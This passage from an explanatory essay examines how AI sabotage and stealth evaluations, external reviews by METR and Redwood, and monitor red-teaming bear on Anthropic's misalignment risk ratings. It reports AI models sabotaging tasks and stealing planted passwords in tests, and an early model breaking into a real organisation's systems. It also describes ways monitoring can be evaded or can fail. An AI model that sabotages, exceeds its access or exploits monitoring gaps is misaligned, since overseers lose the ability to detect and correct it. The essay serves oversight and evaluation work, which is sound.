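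That rehearsal used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much weaker model, so its result may not carry over to Opus 4.6. In a later rehearsal, a person working with an automated auditor found all three saboteurs among five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had trained those saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so they were easier to catch than the attacker in a control evaluation.

The test also measures something very different from what the report is about. A SHADE-Arena side task is a single act in a simulated office or piece of software. In its February company-wide report, Anthropic gave priority to forms of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe far more likely, for example by 50% or more. A model that steals a planted password 18% of the time doesn't have an 18% chance of sabotage on that scale. Most routes to catastrophe would take many steps, so the low chance of several successes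 in a row is relevant, provided that staff respond to the failures along the way.

### METR's review

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report and other materials, and METR reviewed both the February 11 version and a revised version of March 3. In its review of the February version, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found several places where the reasoning or analysis was weak, and several subclaims that needed support from more analysis and experiments.

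METR's main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more of the same kind. This matters for how Anthropic used the 18% stealth rate. That rate helps to show that the model couldn't have deceived the assessment, but the assessment could still have missed misbehaviour for other reasons.

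METR's confidence also rested partly on the model's weeks of uneventful public use. Such a record is good evidence against frequent, obvious harm but poor evidence against rare or well-hidden harm, for the same reason that a clean sample of 4,000 is.

The record can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the January incident that the company found only in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR wrote its review of Opus 4.6, that early version had already broken into a real organisation's systems without anyone knowing. METR's statement was still accurate, because it referred to public use and the break-in happened during a cybersecurity exercise. But the most anyone could have said about the model as a whole was that there were "no known incidents".

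Experience with Mythos Preview gives a better reason to wait and see how a model behaves in use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use that model widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that tests before deployment remain necessary but can't be the main means of control. This limit also applies to any short control evaluation, since an agent that works for days on a network may get opportunities that no one built into the test.

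### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, it again attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests. It did not cite a stealth rate as a reason.

The sabotage tests bear on a different part of the August argument, the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Anthropic put this claim first in August, whereas a narrower version, that the model couldn't hide its goals, came third in February. Much of the rest of the argument depends on it, because seeing no hostile behaviour is reassuring only if the models couldn't have concealed it. Stealth rates are among the most direct evidence on covert capabilities. The claim stayed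 in place while the rating went up, so the tests seem to have had little to do with the change.

That is a defensible way to treat the two kinds of evidence. The agents in Anthropic's incidents were reckless but did not try to hide, so the incidents gave no reason to think that the models were stealthier than the tests had shown. They did give reason to think that models were more likely to do harm uninstructed. They also showed that the company could take months to find out, which affects the monitoring and response links however good the monitor is. Conversely, in September Anthropic reported the highest LinuxArena stealth rate of any model it had released but left the rating at "low".

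The August claims also show that little of the rating rests on catching a determined attacker. Anthropic says it is likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular situations. For misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, it says only that it is "somewhat likely" to do so. This second case is the closest to a control evaluation, in which the model attacks in every job. Here Anthropic relies mainly on a separate claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment of this kind at all.

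So the rating depends on the alignment assessment, and critics have questioned whether that assessment is reliable enough to support it. Redwood Research argues in a post that neither current capability tests nor auditing games, in which investigators look for a flaw that colleagues trained into a model, provide strong evidence that such assessments are reliable. Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in the corresponding claim about Mythos Preview. Redwood also finds that METR relies on similar claims in its first *Frontier Risk Report*. Agreement between METR and Anthropic that a risk is low is less reassuring if both depend on the same uncertain claim.

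METR also reviewed the August report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find a gap in its argument, but they can't discover that the monitor was off for a week. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

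METR had much more information, including extensive data that Anthropic hasn't published, when it reviewed the same report's section on AI systems doing research and development. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An equally well-informed review of the misalignment section could check how much agent activity the monitors cover and how long staff take to act on an alarm.

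### Testing the monitors

In their October guidance, the US agencies advise operators to use independent evaluators and to have both humans and AI systems red-team their monitors. They don't specify what stealth rate is low enough. Their advice does address several factors that a stealth rate leaves out, because a red team can attack the whole control setup, including the parts that are assumed to work in a standard test.

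Human and AI attackers have different strengths. An AI can make enough attempts to measure how often attacks succeed, and it more closely resembles the agent the operator is worried about. A person can notice that one group of machines isn't connected to the monitor, or that alarms raised on a Friday evening wait until Monday. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers played the part of a model inside Anthropic. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but would almost immediately have been caught if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

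Operators should also say which parts of the system the red team attacked. Three days after publishing its April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended it to clarify that the red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A component can pass such a test even if the system fails elsewhere, for example because nobody reads the component's alarms.

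For the invented web server, an independent evaluator could plant a few harmless thefts among the agent's ordinary jobs without warning the staff who handle alarms. The evaluator could then record how many thefts were visible to the monitor, how many it flagged, how long the staff took to shut the agent out, and whether the password had reached the second computer by then.
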